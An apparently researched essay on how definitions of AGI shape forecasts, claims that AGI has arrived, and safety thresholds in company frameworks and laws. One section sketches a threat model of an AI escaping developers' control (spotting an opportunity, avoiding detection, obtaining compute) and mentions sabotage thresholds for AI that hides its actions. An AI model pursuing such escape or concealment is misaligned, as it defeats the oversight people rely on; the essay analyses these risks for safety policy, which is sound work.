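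The human yardstick has a smaller role in SAI, though. The AGI Score uses human abilities to decide which tasks count, while SAI also uses human interests. People care about predicting hurricanes a week ahead, but nobody can do it unaided, so that task counts for SAI and not for the AGI Score. Goldfeder and colleagues are right that SAI's list is wider and probably more useful.

They are less convincing when they argue that generality itself is a poor aim. They expect a system that both predicts protein structures and folds laundry to be worse at each than a specialist, because the tasks compete for limited resources. Tasks do sometimes compete, but learning one can also help with related ones, as the paper acknowledges. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and it also writes software and operates a computer. A mathematics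 specialist of the same size might have scored higher, but by at most 2.4 percentage points.

SAI is also closer to AGI than its name suggests. Goldfeder and colleagues say their definition most resembles Chollet's, except that they object to calling it general. But a system that can learn any task that matters to people is highly adaptable, which is one of the things people commonly mean by "general".

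### A yardstick that isn't universal

A measure can be useful without covering everything. In the eighteenth century, James Watt described steam engines in horsepower because mine owners and brewers wanted to know how many horses an engine would replace. The comparison didn't require horses to be the most powerful things possible, or engines to do everything a horse can do, such as jump a fence.

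Hendrycks and colleagues use the same comparison, describing overall intelligence as the horsepower of an engine whose parts are the ten abilities. Watt's unit worked because horses and engines both do mechanical work, which he could measure the same way for each. He also fixed the unit at a definite amount of work per minute, so it no longer mattered which horse a buyer had in mind. Hendrycks and colleagues' score lacks both features, because the ten abilities have no common unit and researchers haven't agreed on a standard human.

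The human yardstick works best for questions about people. An employer deciding whether to use an AI system for bookkeeping needs to compare it with the bookkeepers she could hire. An average over the general population won't help her much, and neither will a score that includes musical rhythm. Burnell and colleagues similarly say that tests of cognitive faculties can't replace testing a system on the work it will do.

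## What the choice of definition does to forecasts and to claims that AGI is here

People who give different dates for AGI are often forecasting different things. Even a small change of wording can move a date by decades.

### Every task or every job

The clearest example of how the definition changes forecasts is a survey of 2,778 AI researchers in autumn 2023. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked some of them when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and others when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply. Both questions were about what would be feasible, not what employers would adopt. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of the first by 2047 and of the second by 2116.

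These milestones are nearly the same, and their dates are in an odd order. Jobs consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task could presumably do every job. Anyone who expects machines to do every task by 2047 should expect them to do every job by about then too. Yet the 2016 and 2022 surveys also produced a gap of more than 60 years between the two.

Grace and colleagues don't know why. Some researchers may have misread the question about jobs as being about adoption. The earlier questions may also have mattered. Before answering, the group asked about jobs had to give dates for truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then name a job they thought would be among the last to go. They may have read "every" with that hard case in mind, while the group asked about "every task" may have pictured a typical one.

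The format of the answers also made a large difference. Researchers who named the year by which they saw a 50% chance of machines doing every task put it 17 years away on average. Those who gave probabilities for fixed dates put it 34 years away.

AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* found evidence that other writers report the earlier date, for tasks, far more often than the date for jobs. Writers can also change the wording when they report a forecast. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* changed the condition to "better or more cheaply", which a machine could meet by doing the work more cheaply but badly.

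### What recent forecasters are predicting

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May 2026 survey of AI experts and superforecasters, who are people with an unusually good record of predicting events. The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional (by 2025 standards) on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system also has to cost no more than five times as much as the human labour.

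The median expert saw an 80% chance of this happening before 2100 and, if it did happen, expected it in 2050. Superforecasters also gave 80%, but expected it in 2047. Because the 2050 date is conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, the experts' answers imply only about a 40% chance by 2050 (half of 80%). On the same condition, they gave a 75% chance of arrival by 2065, which implies a 60% chance overall. An even chance therefore falls in the late 2050s.

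The panellists were forecasting when more than half of the panel would agree that AGI existed, which is different from forecasting when it would exist. The institute had confused forecasts of panellists' views with forecasts of events before. *Introducing LEAP*, its announcement of the panel, described a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. A reader objected that the question had asked what panellists would say, and the institute corrected its report.

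Other forecasters have used stricter definitions, or none. At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis defined AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of humans, "and I mean all", including those of the greatest scientists and artists. He put it five to ten years away, according to *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is* (Kahn, 2026). Elsewhere he has required only that a system can do "pretty much any cognitive task". A chart in FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* is similarly ambiguous, with "all cognitive labor" in its heading and "most cognitive labor" in its caption.

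Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026* predicts "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, asks how anyone will grade this prediction a year from now without a definition. Benaich is stricter than most about grading. He graded his ten predictions for the previous year as two right, five partly right and three wrong, and he requires a prediction with several conditions to meet all of them.

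The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*, mostly avoids the term "AGI" and forecasts named milestones instead. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

| Milestone | Forecasters | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | AI researchers, 2023 | 50% by 2047 |
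| Machines can do every job better and more cheaply | AI researchers, 2023 | 50% by 2116 |
| Most of an expert panel agrees that AGI exists | AI experts, spring 2026 | 80% before 2100; if so, 2050 |
| AI has every human cognitive capability | Hassabis, January 2026 | In five to ten years |
| AI can automate all white-collar work | Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | 35% to 65% before 2028 |

Definitions can't explain all of these differences. Lifland and colleagues' milestone requires AI to beat top experts at virtually all tasks, which is more than the institute's panel required, yet they expect it decades sooner. They had newer evidence, including METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. They also disagree with most experts about how fast AI will improve.

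### Why uneven abilities spread the dates

The choice of definition matters most when an AI system is much better at some things than others. Suppose human level is 100 on each of ten abilities, and a system scores 140, 130, 120, 110, 100, 90, 80, 70, 60 and 20. Its average is 92, and each score rises by four points a year.

| What the definition requires | Years until the system qualifies |
|---|---|
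| An average of 100 | 2 |
| Human level on six of the ten | 2.5 |
| Human level on eight of the ten | 7.5 |
| Human level on all ten | 20 |

A system that scored 92 on every ability would meet all four definitions in two years. For the jagged system, the gap between the first and the last is

(average score − lowest score) / progress per year = (92 − 20) / 4 = 18 years.

The gap would shrink if progress sped up or if developers concentrated on the weakest ability. At 12 points a year it would be only six years, so someone who expects very rapid progress has less reason to care which definition people use.

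When a definition requires AI to have every human ability, a longer list of abilities also makes the forecast date later. Suppose AI reaches human level on each task at an independent random time, centred on 2040 with a standard deviation of ten years. The average date is 2040 however many tasks there are, but AI reaches human level on the last task, on average, in about 2055 if there are ten tasks, 2065 if there are 100 and 2072 if there are 1,000. Two people with identical views about AI could therefore give dates 17 years apart because one listed ten tasks and the other listed 1,000.

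The AGI Score is one of the strict definitions, even though it looks like an average, because a system can reach the pass mark of 100% only by getting full marks on every ability.

Results from late 2026 show how uneven the profiles still are. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3, the test with unfamiliar games, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). It used a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, and scored 70.3% on the standard one. The same month, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

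Those are different models, but comparing the two tests within each model gives a similar result. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with the adapted setup and about 21% on the Remote Labor Index. Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard version of ARC-AGI-3, according to Mowshowitz, and 41.3% on the index. If we average the two scores, both models get about 60%, but if we use the lower score, Fable's is about twice Astra's.

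Neither score, though, measures how much of one person's ability an AI has. A freelance architect would fail most of the index's projects in video or game design, so 41.3% may well be more than any one person could score. The best agent scored only 2.5% in October 2025, when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the test in *Remote Labor Index*.

### The argument in *Nature*

In February 2026, Chen, Belkin and two colleagues at the University of California San Diego argued in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* that AGI had already arrived. They start from a common informal definition of AGI as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. According to Johnson, they think general intelligence doesn't need to be perfect, master every task, work like a human mind or exceed one.

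They then sort the evidence into three tiers. The lowest is ordinary literacy and conversation. The second is expert performance, such as olympiad gold medals and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which hardly any human achieves. They argue that leading language models had already reached the first two, and that we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence. They conclude that if individual humans have general intelligence, language models do too.

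The argument assumes that humans have general intelligence. Chen and colleagues call the opposite view coherent, but set it aside as "too disconnected from most AI discourse". That was an odd description, since LeCun and Hassabis had argued about it in public two months earlier. In a discussion at Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the philosopher Kenny Easwaran identified this assumption as the important step. Chen and colleagues think Turing would have shared it, but Easwaran points out that Turing's idea of universality was about computation, and isn't sure Turing would have applied it to intelligence.

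The argument depends less than it seems to on the assumption that people are general. If LeCun is right that they aren't, the comparison still holds, and the conclusion becomes that language models are no narrower than people. This would change only whether either should be called general.

The philosopher Daniel Story raised a more damaging objection in the same discussion. Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by what humans can do, but they call it an anthropocentric bias when critics point out that humans also control their bodies. They reply that Stephen Hawking's paralysis didn't make him less intelligent, but this shows only that one ability is inessential. A definition that drops an ability whenever a machine lacks it would be easy to meet, so they need an independent way to decide which abilities are essential.

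Tim Maudlin, another philosopher, objected that behaviour can't be enough to show intelligence. In principle, a gigantic table could list a good answer to every possible question, and looking answers up in it would take no intelligence. With an alphabet of 30 characters, there are about 10¹⁴⁷⁷ possible messages of 1,000 characters. Maudlin accepts that nobody could build a table that large, but says this doesn't matter to a conceptual point. Tech Policy Press' *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* similarly attacks functionalism, which it describes as the assumption that whatever consistently behaves intelligently is intelligent.

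These objections apply to the word "intelligence" but not to "general", since the table would have enormous breadth, whatever else it lacked. *Turing cycles* (2026) also criticizes the terms, noting that Chen and colleagues switch from "general intelligence" to "AGI" as though the two were the same.

The psychologist Gary Marcus and two colleagues replied in *Nature* that doing well on benchmarks isn't the same as being flexible in the real world. Marcus adds in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that benchmarks are often easy to game. The reply was strong at the time, because the best agent on the Remote Labor Index had completed only 2.5% of the projects a few months earlier. Fable has since completed 41.3%, which weakens the reply but still leaves most of the projects undone.

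Chen and colleagues are least convincing about learning. Critics point out that children learn concepts from a few examples, while language models need vast amounts of text. Chen and colleagues answer that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a year. The two are equally skilled, but adaptability includes how quickly someone learns, and the second player learned ten times faster. Chen and colleagues' evidence made a good case for breadth even in February, but it doesn't show that the models of that time could learn new tasks as people do.

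### The claims about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. Greg Brockman called it the beginning of "the AGI era" and said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Within days, Nvidia's Jensen Huang announced that AGI had arrived. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* points out that this was his second such announcement of the year. The first time, he had cited the popularity of AI agents. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (Revell, 2026) reports that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's chips and that 400,000 more were on the way. Huang's interest in selling chips is a reason to want a definition from him, though it doesn't make his claim false.

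Because neither man gave one, the AGI Society compared Astra against tests that researchers had proposed earlier, including Turing's imitation game, Steve Wozniak's coffee test, in which a robot has to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen, and Nils Nilsson's employment test, in which a machine has to do the jobs people are paid to do. The society found no generally accepted test for AGI. For the imitation game, it relied on results from earlier GPT models. Johnson mentions one of these, a 2025 study in which judges identified GPT-4.5 as human 73% of the time, more often than they identified the actual humans as human.

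Astra itself scored 97.6% on the hardest FrontierMath problems but 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 41.4% on AutomationBench. ARC Prize, which runs ARC-AGI-3, warned that a top score on its test would not prove that a system was AGI. The society also objects to counting the abilities of several systems as if one system had them all. OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, came from a more capable internal model, and Astra only helped to formalise and check it.

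The society's list includes ten tasks that Marcus and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage agreed on for a bet about what AI will be able to do by the end of 2027. The tasks include following the plot of a new film, learning a new video game within hours and turning written mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. If an AI system could do eight of the ten, that would count as strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. Marcus cited these tasks in his response to Huang.

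Requiring eight of the ten tasks is a sensible compromise between averaging the scores and requiring all ten, because it tolerates two weaknesses. But three of the tasks are writing a Pulitzer-worthy book, writing an Oscar-worthy screenplay and making a Nobel-worthy discovery, and passing requires at least one of them. Nearly every human would therefore fail, including people Marcus would certainly call generally intelligent.

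Blaise Agüera y Arcas thinks AGI arrived years ago. In 2023 he and Peter Norvig, a leading AI researcher, argued that language models already qualified because they could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. He told Musser that language is an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system that masters it gains a much broader capacity. For example, predicting the next word of a text about chemistry or divorce takes some knowledge of the subject.

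Musser notes that people don't work this way, since brain damage can remove language and leave mathematics and chess intact. That doesn't refute Agüera y Arcas, who says that language models have no such separation. The view's weakness is that it sets no minimum level of performance. A model that answers questions on every subject badly would qualify, so his date of 2023 marks when machines became broad, not when they became useful or dangerous.

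Joscha Bach and Ben Goertzel, two veterans of the field, told Musser that current systems fall short of AGI. Bach wants a system that learns better than people do from far less reading. Goertzel finds that Astra only does faster what he could do himself, and that it lacks a creative spark. Like most people in this dispute, they disagree with Brockman more about which missing ability should disqualify Astra than about what it can do.

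### Whether to forecast something else

One response is to stop forecasting AGI and predict measurable outcomes instead. The strongest argument for this is that such forecasts can be shown to be wrong. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) checked 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the public had been the most pessimistic. Experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they promised within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

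Todd also underestimated the pace of progress. He predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but it reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. In December 2024, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054, but OpenAI announced its solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. However, most forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment and economic output so far, and Todd's forecast for AI companies' revenue may prove too high.

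The same experts underestimated nearly every ability measured since, which is a reason to suspect that their AGI dates are too late. But none of this evidence directly shows whether 2050 is a good forecast for AGI.

People can agree about future benchmark scores and still disagree about when human-level AI will arrive. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 and people who expected it later predicted benchmark scores about equally well. Some people who expect it later think scores will rise just as fast, but that the scores mean less.

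METR's *time horizon* has the same problem. It is the time a human expert would need for a software task that a model completes at a given success rate. The institute's median expert expected models to complete eight-hour tasks 80% of the time by 2030, and the median superforecaster expected this by 2028. Anyone can check these forecasts, but it is much harder to say what such a score would imply. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) ask when a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than its AI ones, but they admit it's unclear what time horizon corresponds to this, or whether any finite one does.

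Daniel Kokotajlo's estimates show how difficult it is to interpret even a precise measurement. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that he cut the required horizon from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He also thought horizons were doubling every four months. Going from one year to three takes about 1.6 doublings, so this one judgement, which was partly a matter of impression, made the forecast date about six months earlier.

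The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving has compared AGI to a place whose boundary matters only when you get close to it. A driver leaving Edinburgh can follow signs to London without knowing where London begins, but a driver in the suburbs who has to pay a toll at the boundary needs to know exactly where it is. By the same reasoning, the term "AGI" was good enough when every version of it seemed far away. It works badly now that some versions may already exist and others may be 20 years away, so forecasters would do better to name the version they mean.

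Giving up the idea altogether would have a drawback, however, because a list of milestones doesn't show whether machines can do most of what people do. Each milestone covers one kind of ability, and developers can train their models for it. A 20-year-old choosing a career wants to know whether there will be work that machines can't do better and more cheaply than people, which Grace and colleagues asked about in 2023. A forecast about eight-hour programming tasks is of little use to her.

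## Safety thresholds and whether they need a notion of general intelligence

Forecasters can leave "AGI" vague, but a safety rule must specify when it applies. A *capability threshold* is a level of ability at which a developer or a law requires extra safeguards. Most existing thresholds concern particular dangers, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and don't mention AGI.

### What the companies' frameworks measure

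Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds. One is for AI that could significantly help people with a basic technical education make known chemical or biological weapons, and another is for AI that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new ones. A third is for AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have access to sensitive assets, and that can act alone and hide what they do well enough to carry out serious sabotage. The last is about automating research, for now only AI research.

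The research threshold comes closest to a test of human-level ability. Anthropic considers it met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. Anthropic also considers it met if AI progress doubles in speed and automated research is a plausible cause.

Anthropic uses "doubling" the pace to mean fitting two normal years of progress into one. In its example, a developer in a normal year uses three times as much computing power and gets three times as much out of each unit, for a combined gain of 9 times. Doubling the pace would raise the gain for the year to 9 × 9 = 81 times. Doubling the researchers' productivity might achieve much less.

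OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches "High" in one of these areas needs safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. For self-improvement, "Critical" means either a "superhuman research-scientist agent" or several months of progress at five times the 2024 pace. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that OpenAI hasn't explained how such an agent would differ from today's systems, which are already superhuman at some narrow tasks. It adds that outside organisations tested GPT-5.5 for biological and cyber risks but not for self-improvement.

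The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework covers similar dangers and adds harmful manipulation. One of its research thresholds is reached when an AI can fully automate the work of any team at Google that improves AI, at roughly the same cost.

These thresholds compare machines with particular people doing a particular job, so a system might meet them while being poor at much else. Noahpinion, an economics blog, describes an open-ended AI safety project in which Anthropic's models improved performance by 97% and two human researchers improved it by 23% in a similar amount of time. But this was one project, and replacing a whole research staff would take a much wider range of abilities, including choosing what to work on and noticing when a result is wrong. The research thresholds therefore require some breadth, although nobody has to measure it separately.

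OpenAI comes closer to general ability in its list of risks that it is still studying. The list includes "long-range autonomy", which roughly means pursuing a goal for a long time without help. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also has risk tiers for loss of control. The framework mentions AGI when it states the company's mission, but AGI isn't one of the tiers.

### Laws, bills and a contract

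GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes company frameworks as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. But the laws use different triggers. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and it places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same revenue figure, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A similar law in Illinois will also require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, as Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

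Computing power and revenue are much easier to check than ability. But a fixed amount of computing power produces more ability every year. If efficiency tripled annually, as in Anthropic's example, then after three years a developer could match today's 10²⁶-operation model with about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, well below California's threshold.

Some of these laws do refer to generality, meaning breadth. SB 53 covers only models "designed for generality of output" that can adapt to a wide range of tasks. The European Union's AI Act similarly defines a general-purpose model by its "significant generality", and neither law requires a comparison between the model and a person. The European Commission's guidelines treat computing power and the ability to produce text, speech, images or video as signs of generality, but exclude a large model that can only transcribe speech.

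The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a US Senate bill introduced by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal in September 2025, relies on a notion of general intelligence. It defines "artificial superintelligence" partly as AI that can match or exceed people across most domains. Such an AI would also be able to work alone for long periods and potentially change itself in ways that escape human control. The bill would set up a testing programme at the Department of Energy, but its definition doesn't list the domains or set a pass mark. A system that only equals people in most domains, which many writers would call AGI, could count as superintelligent under the bill.

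US government terminology has since become less precise. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announces an executive order to replace the term "artificial intelligence", under the heading "Ushering in Super Intelligence". If officials call every AI system super intelligence, they can't use the term to distinguish the most powerful ones.

The best-known legal use of the term AGI was in OpenAI's early agreement with Microsoft, which gave Microsoft no rights to AGI and let OpenAI's board decide when AGI had arrived. The Information reported in 2024 that the companies had also defined AGI financially, as a system able to earn about $100 billion in profit. In October 2025, they agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI, and that OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel had verified one.

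OpenAI and Microsoft removed that trigger in April 2026. OpenAI's payments now continue until 2030, up to a cap, regardless of its technological progress, and Microsoft keeps a non-exclusive licence to OpenAI's models and products until 2032. Greg Brockman's announcement of the AGI era in September therefore did not change what OpenAI owed.

| Rule | Trigger | Comparison with people |
|---|---|---|
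| Anthropic's policy | Weapons, sabotage, automated research | Anthropic's own researchers |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Weapons, cybersecurity, self-improvement | A research scientist |
| Google DeepMind's framework (2025) | Weapons, cybersecurity, manipulation, automated research | A research team at Google |
| California's SB 53 | Computing power and revenue | None |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's definition | Ability, autonomy and self-modification | People, across most domains |
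| OpenAI and Microsoft, until April 2026 | AGI, verified by a panel | Humans at most valuable work, in OpenAI's charter |

### Dangerous without being general

Safety thresholds shouldn't wait for AGI, mainly because a system can be dangerous in some respects while remaining far below people in others. On December 5, 2026, the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* announced that each company, while testing unreleased models, had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government first and are withholding their methods and the names of the algorithms. They see no immediate threat to the public and say the newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers are unaffected, but both have moved up their own switch to those standards to the first half of 2027.

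Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery is valid and concerns algorithms now in use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). If a criminal could use such a weakness to read private messages or forge a signature, the harm would be the same whether or not the model that found it could also follow the plot of a film. A rule that applied only to systems with an AGI Score of 100% could miss this danger.

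The companies haven't said how broad the unreleased models are, so this isn't an example of a narrow system causing trouble. The argument holds without one, because the danger comes from a single ability, regardless of what else the system can do. AlphaFold shows that a system can be superhuman at one task and do little else.

The example also shows that separate tests can miss dangers. A cybersecurity test made up of hacking exercises might not detect the ability to find a flaw in the mathematics of a cipher, because that is different from breaking into a computer. Testers can only test for dangers they have thought of, and a model that is very good at mathematics may find dangerous uses for it that nobody has listed.

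Thresholds for one kind of danger can work without any view about general intelligence. OpenAI has announced that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities in a new model, after rating earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as "High". It based that conclusion on test results and expert assessments, and didn't have to decide whether the model was an AGI.

### What separate tests can miss

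Arguments about losing control of AI depend more on generality. An AI that escaped its developers' control would have to notice an opportunity, make a plan, avoid detection, obtain computing power and change the plan when something went wrong. A system that was excellent at four of these but very bad at the fifth might still fail.

Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that the five steps are independent and the system gets one attempt at each. If its chance of success is 90% on four steps but only 5% on the last, its overall chance is

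0.9⁴ × 0.05 = 3%.

If developers fix the weakness and raise the last figure to 90%, the overall chance becomes 0.9⁵, or 59%. The other four abilities haven't changed, so tests of them would give the same results as before. The missing ability might also be harmless in itself, such as remembering what happened last week, and no list of dangerous abilities would include it.

This is a good reason to track breadth, and also learning, because a system that can learn the missing step may not need developers to fix the weakness. It's a weaker reason to wait for human-level ability at everything, because a system that is bad at some steps can still succeed if it can try a thousand times or get help from a person or another AI. Anthropic's sabotage threshold requires only a "moderate" capacity for autonomous action and deception, combined with extensive access. A system like that may be more dangerous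 than a more capable one without the access.

Google DeepMind plans its safety work around a general standard. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Rohin Shah and colleagues prepare for AI that matches the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, the second-highest level in *Levels of AGI*. They want safety methods for systems that can hold conversations, act on their own, reason and learn new concepts. They assume that AI will keep improving past the human level, and that its general abilities won't make large, sudden jumps relative to the computing power and research put into it.

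The 99th percentile is a sensible level to plan for, because researchers then have to ask whether their methods will still work when an AI's supervisors can't follow its reasoning. But it would be a poor trigger for safeguards, because few people could meet it and a system might become hard to control well before reaching that level. For misuse, Shah and colleagues instead recommend testing for specific dangerous capabilities.

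### One score or many tests

The more closely AI abilities rise and fall together, the better a single overall score could give early warning of danger. The studies that treat AI systems as test subjects generally found a strong factor shared across abilities, but some evidence suggests that it has weakened.

Suppose scores on a dangerous ability and scores on an overall test both follow a bell curve, and a model becomes dangerous when it is 2 standard deviations above average on the first. A regulator sounds an alarm whenever a model is at least 1 standard deviation above average on the second. If the two scores have a correlation of *r*, a model exactly at the danger line sets off the alarm with probability

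Φ((2r − 1) / √(1 − r²)),

where Φ(x) is the proportion of the bell curve below *x*. The first two correlations below are Krakauer's averages for the year to March 2024 and for the four models from September 2024 onwards.

| Correlation | Chance that the alarm catches the dangerous model |
|---|---|
| 0.90 | 97% |
| 0.43 | 44% |
| 0 | 16% |

The overall score would be an excellent warning with the higher correlation, but with the lower one it would miss more than half of the models at the danger line, so every danger would need its own test. The 0.43 figure is uncertain, and Krakauer's correlations are between ordinary benchmarks, not between a benchmark and a danger. Developers also train models for particular skills and block some dangerous uses, which could weaken the connection further.

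A high correlation shows that models with better overall scores tend to be better at the dangerous task, but it doesn't show what overall score corresponds to real danger. Finding that score requires testing for the danger directly, just as using a thermometer to detect fever requires knowing what temperature a healthy person has.

The most practical use of an overall score is therefore to decide when to run the other tests. Anthropic did something like this in the 2024 version of its policy, which called for a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective computing power (adjusted for efficiency) or six months of improvements after the main training. The results for each danger then determined the safeguards.

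Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes a different overall measure. Jakub Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist, and wants developers to compare models by *perplexity*, which measures how badly a model predicts text. It is

exp(−(1/N) · Σ ln pᵢ),

where *N* is the number of pieces of text and pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the piece that actually came next. A model that always gives the right piece a probability of ¼ has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing between four equally likely options. If the probability rises to ½, perplexity falls to 2. For a fair comparison, developers would have to use the same text and divide it into pieces in the same way.

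Perplexity can be measured without a human baseline, and a baseline wouldn't help because AI passed the human level years ago. In 2022, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found that people are worse than even fairly small language models at predicting the next piece of text. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers perplexity a good candidate for one measure among several, and quotes someone from METR who thinks it is a much better basis for slowing AI down than computing power alone.

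However, Pachocki's measure applies to the *base model*, before developers train it further to reason or use tools. Two systems built from the same base model have the same score even if only one has had months of training in hacking. In November 2026, Ivanov estimated the effect of later improvements in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*. Among reasoning models that anyone can download, general ability at a fixed perplexity rose 52% as fast as the overall trend (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If that held for the leading companies' models, which Ivanov isn't sure of, two years under a cap on perplexity would still bring roughly as much progress as one year without it.

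### Thresholds based on change

Some proposals are based on how much AI has changed rather than on how it compares with humans. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued in September that developers must slow down so that work on preventing risks can keep up. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he proposed laws that would include a speed limit on AI improving itself. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, developers would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one, and the law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

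*Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Amodei recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has adopted one of 14 days. The company can still use the new model for safety and security work during that time. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) notes that Amodei calls the wait an experiment and may lengthen it. He also wrote that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a company could lose its lead if it alone observed a long wait.

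The length of the wait matters a good deal. Suppose a company normally takes 90 days to develop each new frontier model and makes no progress during the wait. A 14-day wait would reduce the number of new models per year by about 13%, a 60-day wait by 40%, and a 90-day wait by 50%. The real reductions would be smaller, because researchers could keep using the previous model.

A rule like this doesn't need a definition of AGI, but it does need a way to tell when one model is "significantly more capable" than another. If the threshold were a 20% improvement, a company could make three improvements of 10% and end up 33% ahead without having to wait. Lawmakers could prevent this by comparing each new model with the last one that went through a wait. They would still need an overall score, and the more unevenly abilities improved, the more the result would depend on which abilities the score included.

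Anthropic's threshold for faster progress shows how hard change is to measure. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a November 10 filing in which Anthropic says it has met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, the company had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet it. The two statements are compatible because the filing describes a trend rather than that model alone.

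Outside reviewers had already found the question close. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the line by July 15, though it agrees that they posed little catastrophic risk at the time. Zinner reports that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from Anthropic's private figures, just short of the required doubling, and that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the line. A company that waited for clear evidence that progress had doubled would probably get it only after the fact, so it makes sense for Anthropic to count expected progress too. But outsiders can't check the forecasts, because Anthropic hasn't published enough of them.

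The threshold also depends on things other than AI's abilities. In July, Anthropic decided that the threshold would not be met if AI made research dramatically faster than it would otherwise be, but overall progress stayed constant or slowed. For example, a shortage of chips could halve the pace of progress while AI doubled it. The AI would be as good at research as it would be without the shortage, but the company wouldn't have reached the threshold. That is reasonable for a rule meant to detect runaway self-improvement, though it could leave a company unprepared if the shortage ended suddenly.

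Measures of change also miss some dangers, because they track how fast models improve and not the level already reached. A model that can already help make a weapon remains dangerous even if its successors improve slowly. These measures can also miss a sudden gain in one ability, because a model that becomes able to break an important cipher might be no better than its predecessor at law, biology or bookkeeping, and its overall score would hardly change.
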